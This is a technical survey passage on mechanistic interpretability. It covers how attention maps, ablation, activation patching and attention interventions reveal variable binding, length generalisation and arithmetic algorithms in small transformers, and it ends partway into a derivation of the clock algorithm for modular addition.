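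### A lookup in two layers

Exoo and colleagues studied variable binding in a network with two layers and one head per layer. It adds modulo 59, so the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. The problem c=1, f=17, a=42, f+19 enters the network as 16 tokens, with dots for padding:

· · · · c 1 · f 17 a 42 · + f 19 =

The operands are always at positions 13 and 14, counting from 0, and the equals sign is at position 15. The answer is 17 + 19 = 36. For a + 19, the sum would be 61 and the answer would be 2.

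| Layer | Query token | Attends to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 17 and 42 | c, f and a | each number's vector now includes its name |
| 1 | = | f and 19 (positions 13 and 14) | the equals sign's vector now includes the name f |
| 2 | = | 17 and 19 | the equals sign has both numbers to add |

After the first layer, the vectors at the 17 and at the equals sign both contain the name f. This match gives the 17 a high attention score in the second layer. The vectors at the 1 and the 42 don't match because they contain the names c and a. The model doesn't need to look up the 19 because it is already a number in an operand position.

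The mechanism is a variant of an induction head, an attention head that continues repeated text. In a sequence A B … A, an earlier head copies information about A to B's position. At the second A, the induction head uses this information to attend to B and predicts B again. In the network of Exoo and colleagues, the matching works the same way, but the MLP adds the assigned number instead of repeating it.

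The next table gives the positions that the equals sign should attend to in three of their sequences, if the mechanism is right.

| Problem | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f+19, with f=17 | 13 and 14 | 8 and 14 |
| 17+32 | 13 and 14 | 13 and 14 |
| b+f, with b=47 and f=6 | 13 and 14 | 10 and 8 |

The first-layer row stays the same, so averaging by position works there. In the second layer, the targets move with the assignments.

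### Evidence from the scores

The attention maps alone don't show why the 17 attends to the f, which is both the previous token and the nearest name. Exoo and colleagues therefore calculated the first-layer scores directly from the weights, for every pair of token and position vectors. All four combinations of content and position contribute:

- the equals sign scores positions 13 and 14 highly, whatever is there
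- number tokens score names highly
- positions 0 to 11, where the assignments are, also score names highly
- between two positions, the score generally increases towards the right.

Together, these effects make each number attend to the name just before it. But the comparison leaves out the position two places back, because a name never appears there in this format. The head might attend to the latest name or to the previous token, which are the same here. Padding between a name and its number, as in c · 1, would distinguish the two possibilities, although that spacing never appeared in training.

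For the second layer, they calculated how well names match after the first layer has copied them. If e_u and e_v are the embeddings of two names, OV₁ is the first layer's copying matrix and QK₂ the second layer's matching matrix, the score is

$$S_{uv}=(OV_1e_u)^{T}\,QK_2\,(OV_1e_v)$$

With 12 names, this gives a table of 12 by 12 scores. The highest scores are on the diagonal, where u and v are the same name. The calculation covers every name at once, so this pattern can't be the result of choosing convenient sequences.

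To test whether the second layer only has to deliver the two numbers, they removed everything else and computed

$$W_U\,\mathrm{MLP}_2\big(OV_2(a)+OV_2(b)\big)$$

where a and b are the embeddings of the two numbers and W_U is the unembedding matrix. This small circuit gave the right answer for 99.94% of the 3,481 possible pairs, which is all but two. In the full network, the vector entering the MLP was almost parallel to OV₂(a) + OV₂(b). It was also nearly the same whether the problem contained names or numbers. The network therefore uses one addition circuit for both, and that circuit works with periodic functions in the MLP.

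### Two jumps in accuracy

The network learned to add before it learned to look up names. By about step 5,000, it was nearly perfect on problems with two numbers. By then, the vectors of assigned numbers had also begun to encode their names, and a linear probe could identify the right name from a number's vector about 80% of the time.

Accuracy on problems with variable names jumped between training steps 5,300 and 5,400. Before the jump, in a problem with one name and one number, the equals sign in the first layer attended only to the number. The table of name-matching scores was only weakly diagonal. After the jump, the equals sign attended to both operands, and the table was strongly diagonal.

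The second jump, between steps 14,500 and 16,000, affected names that training had excluded from one of the two operand positions. At the start, the network solved none of the two-name problems in which b came second. (The paper gives b's excluded position as the first in one place and the second in another.) The equals sign attended less to b than to other names in the first layer, and it failed to attend to b's number in the second layer. As the first-layer attention score for b rose, the second-layer score and the accuracy rose too, even though training never included such problems. The finished network correctly answered 99.6% of problems with names in excluded positions.

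Exoo and colleagues also explain mathematically why the matching develops. They assume a simplified network in which the first layer and the MLP already work. The main term in the gradient that trains the second layer's matching weights is then

$$\sum_v \big(W_{OV}^{1}e_v\big)\big(W_{OV}^{1}e_v+p_T\big)^{T}$$

where v runs over the names, W¹_OV is the first layer's copying matrix and p_T is the position vector of the equals sign. The product of a copied name with itself raises the score of keys that carry the same name as the query. The part with p_T raises the score of every key that carries a name, so it favours none of them. The proof explains the second layer's matching but takes for granted that the first layer has already put the names in place.

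### Chains of assignments

A name can also refer to another name. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer network with eight heads per layer on programs of 17 lines. Each of the first 16 lines sets a letter equal to a digit or to an earlier letter, and the last line asks for the value of one letter. For example, finding z from the lines b=8, q=b and z=q requires following a chain of three assignments. The full programs have chains of up to four assignments, along with chains irrelevant to the query.

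Training had three phases:

- Up to step 800, accuracy was about 12%. The network had learned only that the answer is a digit.
- From step 1,200 to 14,000, accuracy was around 56%. The network often gave the number on the first or second line, whatever the query was.
- From step 34,000, accuracy rose to over 99%, wherever the answer was.

The shortcut in the second phase works surprisingly often. The first line always assigns a digit because there is no earlier letter to refer to, and the program generator is more likely to extend long chains, which tend to start near the top.

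To trace the final mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of the chain and patched internal states from the altered program into the original run. In the example, information about the 8 moves to the b in q=b, then the q in z=q, then the z in the query, and finally the colon after it, where the network predicts the answer.

For programs whose answer comes after the second line, patching also identified the heads involved. Head 6.5 (head 5 in layer 6) and, to a lesser extent, head 7.7 carry out the first step. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 carry out the second and third steps, and heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 move the result to the colon. Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and third steps, so the network doesn't have a separate head for each step. Patching revealed less about chains of four assignments, where its effect disappeared after the second token in the chain.

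An attention map of the colon's row would therefore show only the end of this lookup. To follow the chain, a researcher has to look at the rows of the letters on the right-hand side of each assignment. The residual vectors at these tokens encode the number and the left-hand letter in separate groups of directions. Swapping only the number's directions changed the answer as expected in 92% of cases, and swapping only the letter's did so in 87%. The network of Exoo and colleagues also stores a number and its name in one vector.

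The trained network still uses the early shortcut. When the answer is on the first line, the number often reaches the colon as early as layer 1. Patching the colon's vector at that point changed the answer in over 80% of these programs at the end of training. When the answer is on a later line, later layers override the shortcut.

The shortcut also makes the network less reliable on unfamiliar programs. Wu and colleagues tested programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on the second line or later, but it dropped sharply for first-line answers in programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. The general mechanism also worked on chains of up to 13 assignments.

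The number on the first line is always the third token, so the shortcut should appear in an early attention map as a strong weight on that position. The general mechanism attends to different positions in each program, so the shortcut would probably stand out most in a map averaged by position over all programs, even though it can't explain the accuracy above 99%. Separate maps for programs with the answer on the first line and for all others would avoid this problem.

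### Does a head copy the name or the number?

The two-layer lookup requires the first layer to copy names and the second to copy numbers, but this can't be confirmed from an attention map. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, tested it in a network that solves systems of equations modulo 23. For example, the network might receive x₇=20 and x₄₂=2 and have to compute x₂₃=x₇+x₄₂. It applies the same two layers repeatedly. The first pass handles variables whose values are given, the second handles variables that depend on those, and so on.

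Each layer has 16 heads. To find out what each one responds to, Altabaa and colleagues added an equation with three operands to the end of a problem. They then changed one operand's name at a time and measured the relative variance of each head's output h at the result token, where the network computes the sum:

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)}{\mathbb E\,\|h\|^2}$$

The numerator is the total variance of the output and the denominator its average squared length. If the output never changes, the relative variance is 0. If each of 128 names produces an output of the same length in a new perpendicular direction, it is 1 − 1/128, or 0.99. For the second layer, they kept the names and changed the operands' numbers by editing earlier equations. In both layers, the heads fell into groups, one for each operand:

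| | First operand | Second operand | Third operand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 (names changed) | heads 4, 8 | heads 5, 12 | heads 3, 7, 11, 14 |
| Layer 2 (numbers changed) | heads 0, 8, 15 | heads 5, 10 | heads 2, 3, 4, 7, 9 |

The norm-amplification test then measures what each group copies. In this network, a token's vector is a sum of four parts, for syntax, name, operation and number. Altabaa and colleagues added up the copying matrices of the heads in a group and calculated how much the result stretches or shrinks each part x:

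$$\frac{\|W_{OV}\,x\|}{\|x\|}$$

In the first layer, the average was about 15 for names and 5 for the other parts. In the second, it was much higher for numbers than for anything else. The first layer therefore mainly copies names, and the second mainly copies numbers.

A factor of 5 is well above zero, so the first layer also passes on some of the other information. The test measures how strongly the weights transmit each part, but a later layer might not use what it receives. The test also requires knowing the four parts in advance, which is possible here because the network was designed with separate embeddings for them. In an ordinary network, researchers would first have to find the directions that encode names and numbers, as Wu and colleagues did.

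The heads' behaviour in shorter equations shows that they don't select tokens by distance alone. In an equation with three operands, the first operand is six tokens before the result. In an equation with two, the token six places back is the previous equation's result, which is irrelevant. Heads 4 and 8 attend instead to the tokens on either side of it, a separator and an equals sign. Altabaa and colleagues interpret these two tokens as attention sinks.

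The attention maps also change from one pass to the next. Once the network has had enough passes to solve an equation, the first-layer heads no longer concentrate on its operands, probably because the network keeps the result it already has. Averaging over all passes would make these heads look less precise than they are while the network is solving the equation.

Errors provide another measure of how much the maps can explain. The network made only 40 errors in about 23,000 test cases, and Altabaa and colleagues assigned each error to the first step that failed:

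- In 9 cases, a first-layer group put too little weight on its operand. The weight was close to 0 in these cases and usually close to 1 otherwise, so the errors are easy to see in an attention map.
- In 1 case, the second layer failed to copy the right number. They detected this from the heads' outputs, because information about a number can be spread over several tokens, including separators, and a map could be misleading.
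- In 30 cases, both layers delivered the right information and the MLP calculated the wrong sum.

Three quarters of the errors therefore happened after attention was complete. This network was the best of several that differed only in random seed, so the proportions might differ in a less accurate one.

### Symbols without a fixed meaning

In the tasks above, names have no fixed value but numbers do. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, removed fixed meanings altogether. Their network has four layers with eight heads each and receives a list of facts such as bb=c, meaning that b combined with b gives c. The facts come from groups, which are sets with an operation such as addition modulo 3. Each sequence uses a new assignment of the 16 available symbols to group elements, so the network can't learn that b always stands for 1.

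Suppose, as an invented example, that a, b and c stand for 0, 1 and 2 under addition modulo 3, and that the network has seen only bb=c and ba=b. It can still answer several questions:

| Question | Answer | Method |
|---|---|---|
| bb= | c | copy the answer from bb=c |
| ab= | b | copy the answer from ba=b, with the operands swapped |
| ca= | c | ba=b shows that a changes nothing, so the answer is the other symbol |
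| bc= | a | bb=c and ba=b already use c and b, and b gives a different result with each symbol |

The third method is identity recognition, where the identity is an element that changes nothing, and the fourth is cancellation. The network could also answer ab= by identity recognition, so a correct answer wouldn't show which method it had used. Todd and colleagues therefore generated separate test sequences for each method and removed facts that would have allowed copying.

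Head 3.6, in the last layer, does most of the copying. Patching its output from a sequence that contained the answer into one that didn't raised the probability of the answer by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08. For facts with swapped operands, the effect was 0.48.

Copying is the easiest method to see in an attention map. If the exact fact is present, head 3.6 attends to its answer. If only the swapped fact is present, the head attends to that fact's answer and equals sign. If neither is present, it often attends to its own position. The map doesn't show whether the copied answer is right. When the researchers added a false duplicate of a fact, the head attended to both answers and promoted both. In groups where the order of the operands matters, the symbol the head promoted most after a swapped fact was correct in only 32.5% of cases, but it was the one the head attended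 to most in 97%.

Identity recognition combines two effects. Head 3.1 promotes both symbols in the question, and head 3.6 attends to earlier facts containing the identity and suppresses the identity symbol. For ca=, where a is the identity, that would leave c. Head 3.6 promotes a symbol in one case and suppresses it in another, but attention weights are never negative, so an attention map can't show which it is doing. Todd and colleagues found the suppression by multiplying each head's output by the unembedding matrix, which gives the head's direct contribution to each symbol's score.

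They also found a direction in the last attention layer's output that separates questions with the identity from all others. The attention map does not show it. When they added the direction to 5,000 ordinary questions, the network answered with one of the question's own symbols in 99.2% of cases. When they then added a false fact that made the symbol on the left look like the identity, the network chose the one on the right in 96.1% of cases.

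Cancellation is partly visible in the attention patterns. For bc=, head 3.2 would attend to the answers c and b in the facts that begin with b. On average, this head puts 74.4% of its weight on the answers of facts with the same left symbol as the question, though such answers make up only about 2% of the tokens if ten symbols are used equally. Head 3.4 puts 57.1% of its weight on the answers of facts with the same right symbol. Both heads suppress the symbols they attend to.

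To choose among the remaining symbols, the network must also identify which ones belong to the same group. Several heads contribute to this set, and no single attention map shows it. Todd and colleagues found it by patching, using a 16-dimensional part of the last attention layer's output that they trained to carry the set from one sequence to another. After patching, the network gave the answer implied by the new set in 99.8% of cases.

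### Averaging by role

Fixed offsets mostly disappear in these four tasks, so researchers have to average the attention maps by role. Each task needs its own roles:

| Study | What changes position | Useful roles | What the map leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exoo and colleagues | the assigned number | each operand, its name and its number | how the MLP adds |
| Wu and colleagues | every assignment in the chain | each right-hand side by its step in the chain, the query letter, the colon | whether the shortcut or the chain determines the answer |
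| Altabaa and colleagues | the equation that contains an operand's number | first, second and third operand, separately for each pass | whether a head copies names or numbers |
| Todd and colleagues | the facts relevant to the question | answers of facts that share the left symbol, the right symbol or both | whether a head promotes or suppresses a symbol |

Token roles help us interpret attention only if the examples assign different roles to different tokens. When the answer to one of Wu and colleagues' programs is on the first line, the start of the chain and the number on the first line are the same token. However many such programs we include, we can't tell from the average weight on that token which role attracted the attention.

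Intervention results also need to be sorted by role. Haklay and colleagues found that summing a connection's effects over all positions can hide it, because positive and negative effects cancel out. In a name-prediction task with GPT-2 small, this cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 3.9% when they changed only the data sample. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by using the structure of each program's chain to choose where to patch.

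Large language models may combine several kinds of lookup. According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), the prevailing view is that they find a linked item by the position of its group in the text, for example as the second pair in a list. The paper proposes two additional mechanisms, matching the name and using a direct pointer to the item. All three could put a strong attention weight on the same token, so the attention map wouldn't distinguish them. Reordering the pairs while keeping their contents would separate the first mechanism from the other two.

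Even a head that reliably attends to the right item may not be important for the answer. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared three language models with about a billion active parameters each. One task gave the home cities of two people and asked where one of them lives. In the model OLMoE, removing heads that attend to the previous token hurt performance on this task more than removing heads chosen for the attention pattern the task suggests.

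The result was even clearer in Pythia on a related task, in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. Removing the five heads that most favoured the right name raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, while removing the previous-token heads lowered it by 82. Xu attributes this to earlier layers working out the answer before the later heads attend to the name.

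## Testing whether the attention map shows the real algorithm

In Xu's experiments, heads that attended to the right name were not always the ones the answer depended on. The same problem affects every reading of an attention map. Researchers first argued about it in 2019, in work on models that classify text.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the words with the largest attention weights are responsible for a model's output. Their main model was a recurrent network, which passes information from word to word, with a single attention layer on top. In one negative film review, much of the attention fell on the word "waste". Randomly shuffling the weights among the words changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left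 the output almost unchanged, and for this review they found a set that favoured "was".

Jain and Wallace then compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.37, where 1 would mean the same ordering. It was about 0.65 in a simpler model that encoded each word separately. They suspect that the recurrent network lowered the correlation, because its state at one word can contain information about all the others.

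In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so replacing the weights for one review at a time doesn't show that any trained network would attend that way. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, which the model reduces to one number, so many different weightings will give the same result.

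To make the test fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole adversarial networks to copy the original predictions while attending differently. This worked, but the networks' attention differed less from the original than Jain and Wallace's weights did. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each set of weights to a simple classifier that processes each word separately. Its F1 score on film reviews, where 1 is perfect, was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter.

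For some tasks, learned attention weights made little difference. With all weights set equal, the score for classifying news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. An attention map can't explain much about a network that does almost as well without learned weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide an explanation that people find plausible without faithfully describing how the model reached its prediction.

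Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, raised a separate objection by measuring the length of the vectors that the weights multiply. In the language model BERT, a token that separates passages receives very large weights but contributes little, because its vectors tend to be shorter where its weights are larger (rank correlation −0.69).

Recent work treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the debate and conclude that only interventions can show which patterns drive a model's behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example in which a model was told not to use a particular word. The word received 1.1% of the attention when the model used it anyway and 1.2% when the model avoided it, so this measure did not explain the failures.

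In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of four language models. Attention to these tokens increased by 16–24%, but predictions did not improve in two of the models, and the results in the other two were negative or mixed. However, they confirmed the increase only for tokens five places back, but measured its effect on predictions at 40 to 90 places. They also raised the scores in all heads together, so the experiment doesn't show that a particular head's attention is unimportant.

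### Which objections apply to small arithmetic models

Jain and Wallace's shuffling result is unlikely to hold for an adder. A film review usually has many words that support the same verdict, but each digit of 54321+77779 affects the answer differently. Shuffling the weights in row 13 would give the network the wrong digits, so it would usually predict a different number.

The objection about mixed information applies fully only from the second layer onwards, where a token's vector can hold a partial product or the name of a variable. In the first layer, the vector contains only the token and its position, much as in Jain and Wallace's simpler model. Kobayashi and colleagues' point about short vectors applies in every layer.

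Another objection is that networks can solve the same task with very different attention patterns. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, using a task in which a model reads a sequence of brackets and predicts which type closes next. The obvious method is to attend to the last unclosed bracket, but they proved that a two-layer transformer can also solve the task by attending equally to all tokens, because the contributions of matching brackets can cancel out.

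The researchers then trained two-layer networks from 40 random starting points. All the networks reached at least 97% accuracy, but most did not attend to the last open bracket. The average squared difference between two networks' attention matrices was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for random matrices. This difference fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer so that it supplied only each bracket's type and depth.

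The diffuse attention map of Draye and colleagues' ordinary adder suggests that this objection applies to arithmetic. A researcher can't infer a network's attention from the task, or assume that a second network works like the first. But a clear map of one network can still be right even if other networks solve the task differently. Researchers can test the map in four ways, from weakest to strongest: predicting an error, removing a head, patching an internal state or changing the attention itself.

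### Predicting an error

The simplest test needs only the attention map and the network's answers. If a row receives digits from too few columns, the network should fail on sums that depend on the missing columns. Quirke and Barez used this reasoning to predict that their adder would fail on 445+555.

Correctly predicting a failure supports the claim that the network lacks certain information. It doesn't confirm how the network calculates the answer, because every algorithm that uses the same columns lacks the same information. On 555+446, for example, the adder and Quirke and Barez's formula both fail, but they give different wrong answers. Predicting the exact wrong digits is a much stricter test.

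The network can also fail on rare sums because its training included too few of them. The sum 445+554 is a control that helps rule this out. All three of its columns add up to 9, which is even rarer than the pattern in 445+555, but the formula gives the right answer because there is no carry. If the network solves 445+554 but fails on 445+555, rarity alone is a poor explanation for the failure.

### Removing a head

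Ablation goes further than inspecting the attention map because it changes the network. If removing a head causes errors only on sums with a carry, the network needs that head's output for those sums. The result doesn't show what the head computes or whether it works alone.

A small effect from removing a head is harder to interpret, because other components may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer from a language model made another attention layer contribute more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation by comparing a head's direct contribution to the correct token's score with how far the score drops when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, other components have made up for the remaining 0.3.

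Some of what looks like repair may be weaker opposition from other heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examined a name-prediction task and found heads that already worked against the main heads in the intact network. Removing a main head also weakens this opposition, so performance drops less than expected. In either case, a small drop doesn't prove that a head has no role in the task. Researchers may have to intervene on several heads at once, as Quirke and colleagues did with the three borrow heads.

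The test result also depends on the value that replaces a head's output. Suppose that a second-layer head outputs 1 for a carry and 0 for no carry, and that the MLP adds a carry if it receives more than 0.5. A column of random digits produces a carry 45% of the time, so the head's average output is 0.45. The table shows what happens when this average or another value replaces the real output.

| Replacement | Sums with a carry | Sums without a carry |
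|---|---|---|
| Zero | all wrong | all right |
| Average over random sums (0.45) | all wrong | all right |
| Average over a sample with 60% carries (0.6) | all right | all wrong |
| Output from another random sum | 55% wrong | 45% wrong |

The head is the same in every row, but a researcher who used only the third replacement might conclude that its job is to prevent unnecessary carries. The usual objection to averages applies here, since neither 0.45 nor 0.6 ever occurs in the working network. Using outputs from other sums avoids such values and shows that the head matters in both cases.

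### Patching between matched sums

Activation patching replaces a state in the model with one the model actually produced on a different problem. If the answer changes as predicted, replacing the state at that place is sufficient to change it. The prediction is valid only if the two problems have no other difference that affects the digit.

The multiplication network of Satariyan and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the products in a column add up to 37 and the incoming carry is 10, so the total is 47 and the answer digit is 7. We then insert the state from a problem with a carry of 5. If this changes only the carry, the total becomes 42 and the digit becomes 2.

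| Problem that supplies the state | Its total | Digit if the whole total is copied | Counts as a transferred carry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column sum 37, carry 5 | 42 | 2 | yes |
| Column sum 41, carry 5 | 46 | 6 | no |

In the bottom row, the patch works perfectly but counts as a failure, because it copies a different column sum along with the carry.

Satariyan and colleagues ran into this problem with the group averages, which produced the expected digit in only about 10% of cases. Individually matched problems produced it in 85–95% of cases, and the column sums were exactly equal in 90–96% of the matched pairs.

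The 10% is what we would expect by chance. These tests replaced the state in every layer, including the last, where the state of the prediction slot fully determines the digit. If the slot receives the same average every time, the network must give the same digit every time, and that digit will match about one prediction in ten. The 10% is therefore not evidence that the slot lacks the carry. The comparison also changed two things at once, because it matched the sums and used individual states instead of an average.

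The high figure needs care for the same reason, because patching the last layer copies the matched problem's digit directly.

In a stricter version of the test, Satariyan and colleagues left the last layer untouched and varied the difference between the two carries. In column 3, the digit shifted by exactly that difference in 95–100% of cases. A difference of 10 is uninformative because it leaves the digit unchanged.

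Matched sums can't show whether the slot contains the carry alone or the column's total. Pairs with different column sums could, as Satariyan and colleagues point out. If we insert the state from the problem with a column sum of 41 into the one with 37, the possible digits have different meanings:

- 7 means that the patch had no effect
- 2 means that the network took only the carry from the slot
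- 6 means that it took the whole total.

The same mismatch that spoils the first test becomes useful once we record which digit appears instead of counting only successes.

### Forcing or blocking attention

The most direct test changes the attention weights and leaves the rest of the network alone. Adding a large number to a token's attention score forces a head to attend to that token, and setting the score to minus infinity blocks it from doing so. If the model's answer changes as predicted, the answer depends on that link in the attention map.

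When Quirke and Barez's model adds 54321+77779, one head attends to the 4 and the second 7 in row 13, where the model predicts the thousands digit. With the carry, 4 + 7 + 1 = 12, so the digit is 2. If the attention map correctly shows this head's role, forcing the head to attend to the 5 and the first 7 instead should change the digit to 3, because 5 + 7 + 1 = 13. Few other explanations of the head's role would lead us to expect this exact change.

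A negative result would be harder to interpret. The 5 also carries information about its own position, and the network may never have received a digit from that position in row 13. Blocking has a similar weakness because the softmax shifts the blocked weight to other tokens. Either change can break the network without revealing much about how it normally works. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised this objection to replacing attention weights.

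Retraining the network with the new attention avoids this damage, but it only tests whether a network can learn the task with that attention. The original network may have worked differently. Retraining with all attention weights fixed to be equal is still a useful baseline. If the retrained adder performed as well as the original, the learned attention pattern would not be necessary for the task.

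### Where the diagonal band stops

Even if all four tests succeed on sums like those the network trained on, they don't show how it handles longer ones. Duan, Shi and Xu (2023), in *From Interpolation to Extrapolation*, trained transformers on numbers of mostly six digits and then tested them on longer numbers. The answers were written in reverse order, so the correct attention pattern was an anti-diagonal. Accuracy fell from 100% on six-digit sums to 0% on ten-digit sums.

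The attention maps showed the failure clearly. In one example, where a network had to add 1 to a 20-digit number, the anti-diagonal was correct for the six lowest digits and then broke down. The network's answer was also correct up to that point. Two heads in an addition network, one for each operand, failed in the same way beyond the training length.

To test whether attention was the cause, Duan and colleagues extended the band. Their method, attention bias calibration, has four steps:

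1. Average the attention scores of a network that works on short numbers.
2. Average these scores along each diagonal, anti-diagonal and vertical line.
3. Extend the strongest lines to a larger matrix, and block everything else.
4. Add the result to the attention scores of a new network, and train it on the same short numbers.

They also tried setting a narrow attention window by hand. For this, they placed the two digits of each column next to each other in the input, which calibration doesn't require. The table shows the accuracy for addition.

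| Network | 6 digits | 10 digits | 20 digits | 60 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Window, ordinary position code | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Window, position code that repeats every 3 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Window, no position code | 99.95% | 99.81% | 99.76% | 99.35% |
| Extended attention pattern | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Extending the learned attention pattern was enough for the network to add numbers ten times as long as those in training. Duan and colleagues conclude that the network needs only the right attention, but in their own results the attention window alone failed on ten-digit numbers with the ordinary position code. The network still had to distinguish the tokens inside the window, and unfamiliar position codes may have kept it from doing so.

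The method also requires a good pattern to extend, so it could not help with parity, where the ordinary network failed even at the training length.

On short sums, the ordinary network's attention band looked like a general rule for finding the next digit. The longer sums suggest that the network had learned only the positions it needed in training. Averaging more six-digit examples would not have revealed this. Changing the position code can prevent the problem, as position coupling did.

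### Scoring attention against the required tokens

*Attend or Perish* (Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) turns this comparison into a benchmark with six tasks. Each task has a program that lists the earlier tokens needed for each step of the answer. The score is the share of attention on those tokens, calculated by attention rollout over all layers.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model, on each task and tested it inside and outside the training range. The addition task uses numbers with their digits reversed, and the multiplication task includes written intermediate products.

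| Task | Accuracy inside | Accuracy outside | Attention score inside | Attention score outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding several numbers | 96.9% | 1.6% | 13.8% | 7.8% |
| Multiplication | 86.0% | 0% | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| Counting upwards | 100% | 65.7% | 44.3% | 37.7% |
| Reversing a string | 95.8% | 53.8% | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| Looking up assigned values | 100% | 0% | 16.7% | 3.8% |
| Tracking stored bits | 100% | 99.2% | 18.5% | 14.6% |

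The attention score fell in every task. Some of the drop could come from longer inputs, which spread attention over more tokens. Comparing correct and incorrect answers outside the training range gives better evidence. The score was 4.6% for correct answers and 2.4% for errors in string reversal, and 41.4% and 36.9% in counting.

Bit tracking was the exception, with a score of 19.5% for correct answers and 38.3% for the few errors. Spiegel and colleagues take this as a sign of a different kind of error, in which the model attends to the right tokens but still fails. The figures are hard to interpret, though, because both are above the overall average of 14.6%.

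The size of the score means little on its own. When Spiegel and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch on addition, the model scored 17.1% inside the training range but got only 9.4% of answers right. The fine-tuned model put less attention on the required tokens but was right ten times as often. Spiegel and colleagues note that a model can spread its attention over irrelevant tokens without harm if those tokens hardly change the output.

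### A correct map of the wrong rule

Transformers can fail to add numbers longer than those they trained on for several reasons at once. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) separates these reasons in very small transformers trained on all 10,000 sums of two two-digit numbers. These sums include every combination of two digits and an incoming carry, so the networks had seen every step that three-digit addition requires.

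The first obstacle was how the sums were written. A one-layer network solved 92% of sums in the form 49+07=056, but only 0.08% of the same sums with an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056. Position codes that indicated place value barely helped. Adding the longer form to the training data raised accuracy on it to 44%.

After this repair, the network still got almost no real three-digit sums right. In the training data, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1, because it is the carry from the tens. The network continued to treat the hundreds digit as a carry. For 241+320, it would strongly favour a hundreds digit of 0 over the correct 5.

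Shintani added examples that contradicted this rule and compared them with the same number of ordinary examples. Only the contradicting examples made the network favour the true digit. At the same time, the share of attention on lower digits fell from 64–70% to 35–44%, and attention to the higher digits rose. Accuracy on whole answers stayed below 5% because the network now often got the two highest digits right but not the lower ones.

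Later stages repaired the rest of the answer. Each comparison below is with a network trained on the same amount of other data. The last row is from a larger, two-layer network.

| Remaining problem | Additional training examples | Test sums | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower digits don't fit the higher ones | lower digits together with the correct higher digits | no carry into the hundreds | 31% → 54% |
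| Tens digit too low or too high, depending on the carry | examples aimed at this error | carry into the thousands | 66% → 82% |

The second stage matters most for reading attention maps. In two-digit sums, the hundreds row correctly attends to the tens and units, since those digits determine the carry. An analyst could predict this pattern, find it and confirm it by ablation, even though the network still lacked a rule for adding hundreds. Shintani measured total attention to groups of digits and did not trace a full circuit, so the results support this account but do not prove that the shift in attention caused the better predictions.

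*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found a similar limit when it replaced networks' internal states with simpler versions. The simplified models matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input and less well on new ones. Sometimes only the original generalised, and sometimes only the simplified model did.

A correct attention map, confirmed by interventions, can show which digits the network uses for sums like those in training and let researchers predict which answers should change if a link is cut. It can't distinguish between two rules that agree on all those sums, such as "the hundreds digit is the carry" and "add the carry to the hundreds". To tell them apart, researchers need a sum such as 241+320, for which the rules give different answers.

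## When attention only fetches the numbers: modular addition and large language models

Algorithms for adding digits can differ in which digits they need, but many networks read a whole number as one token. The position that predicts the answer then needs both numbers whichever algorithm the network uses, so we would expect the same attention map from every candidate. Researchers have to look for the arithmetic in the embeddings and the MLPs, where it happens.

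### Adding numbers as angles

Modular addition works like a clock. With a modulus of 12, a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) works out how a small transformer performs this kind of addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reviews the transformer's method and calls it the clock algorithm.

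The network's embeddings place the numbers on a circle:

$$E_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

Here p is the modulus, and the whole number k sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. With p = 12 and k = 1, each step is 30°, as on a clock face. The number 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.50, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1). To add the angles, the network uses two trigonometric identities:

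$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb = 0.50\times 0-(-0.87)\times 1=0.87$$
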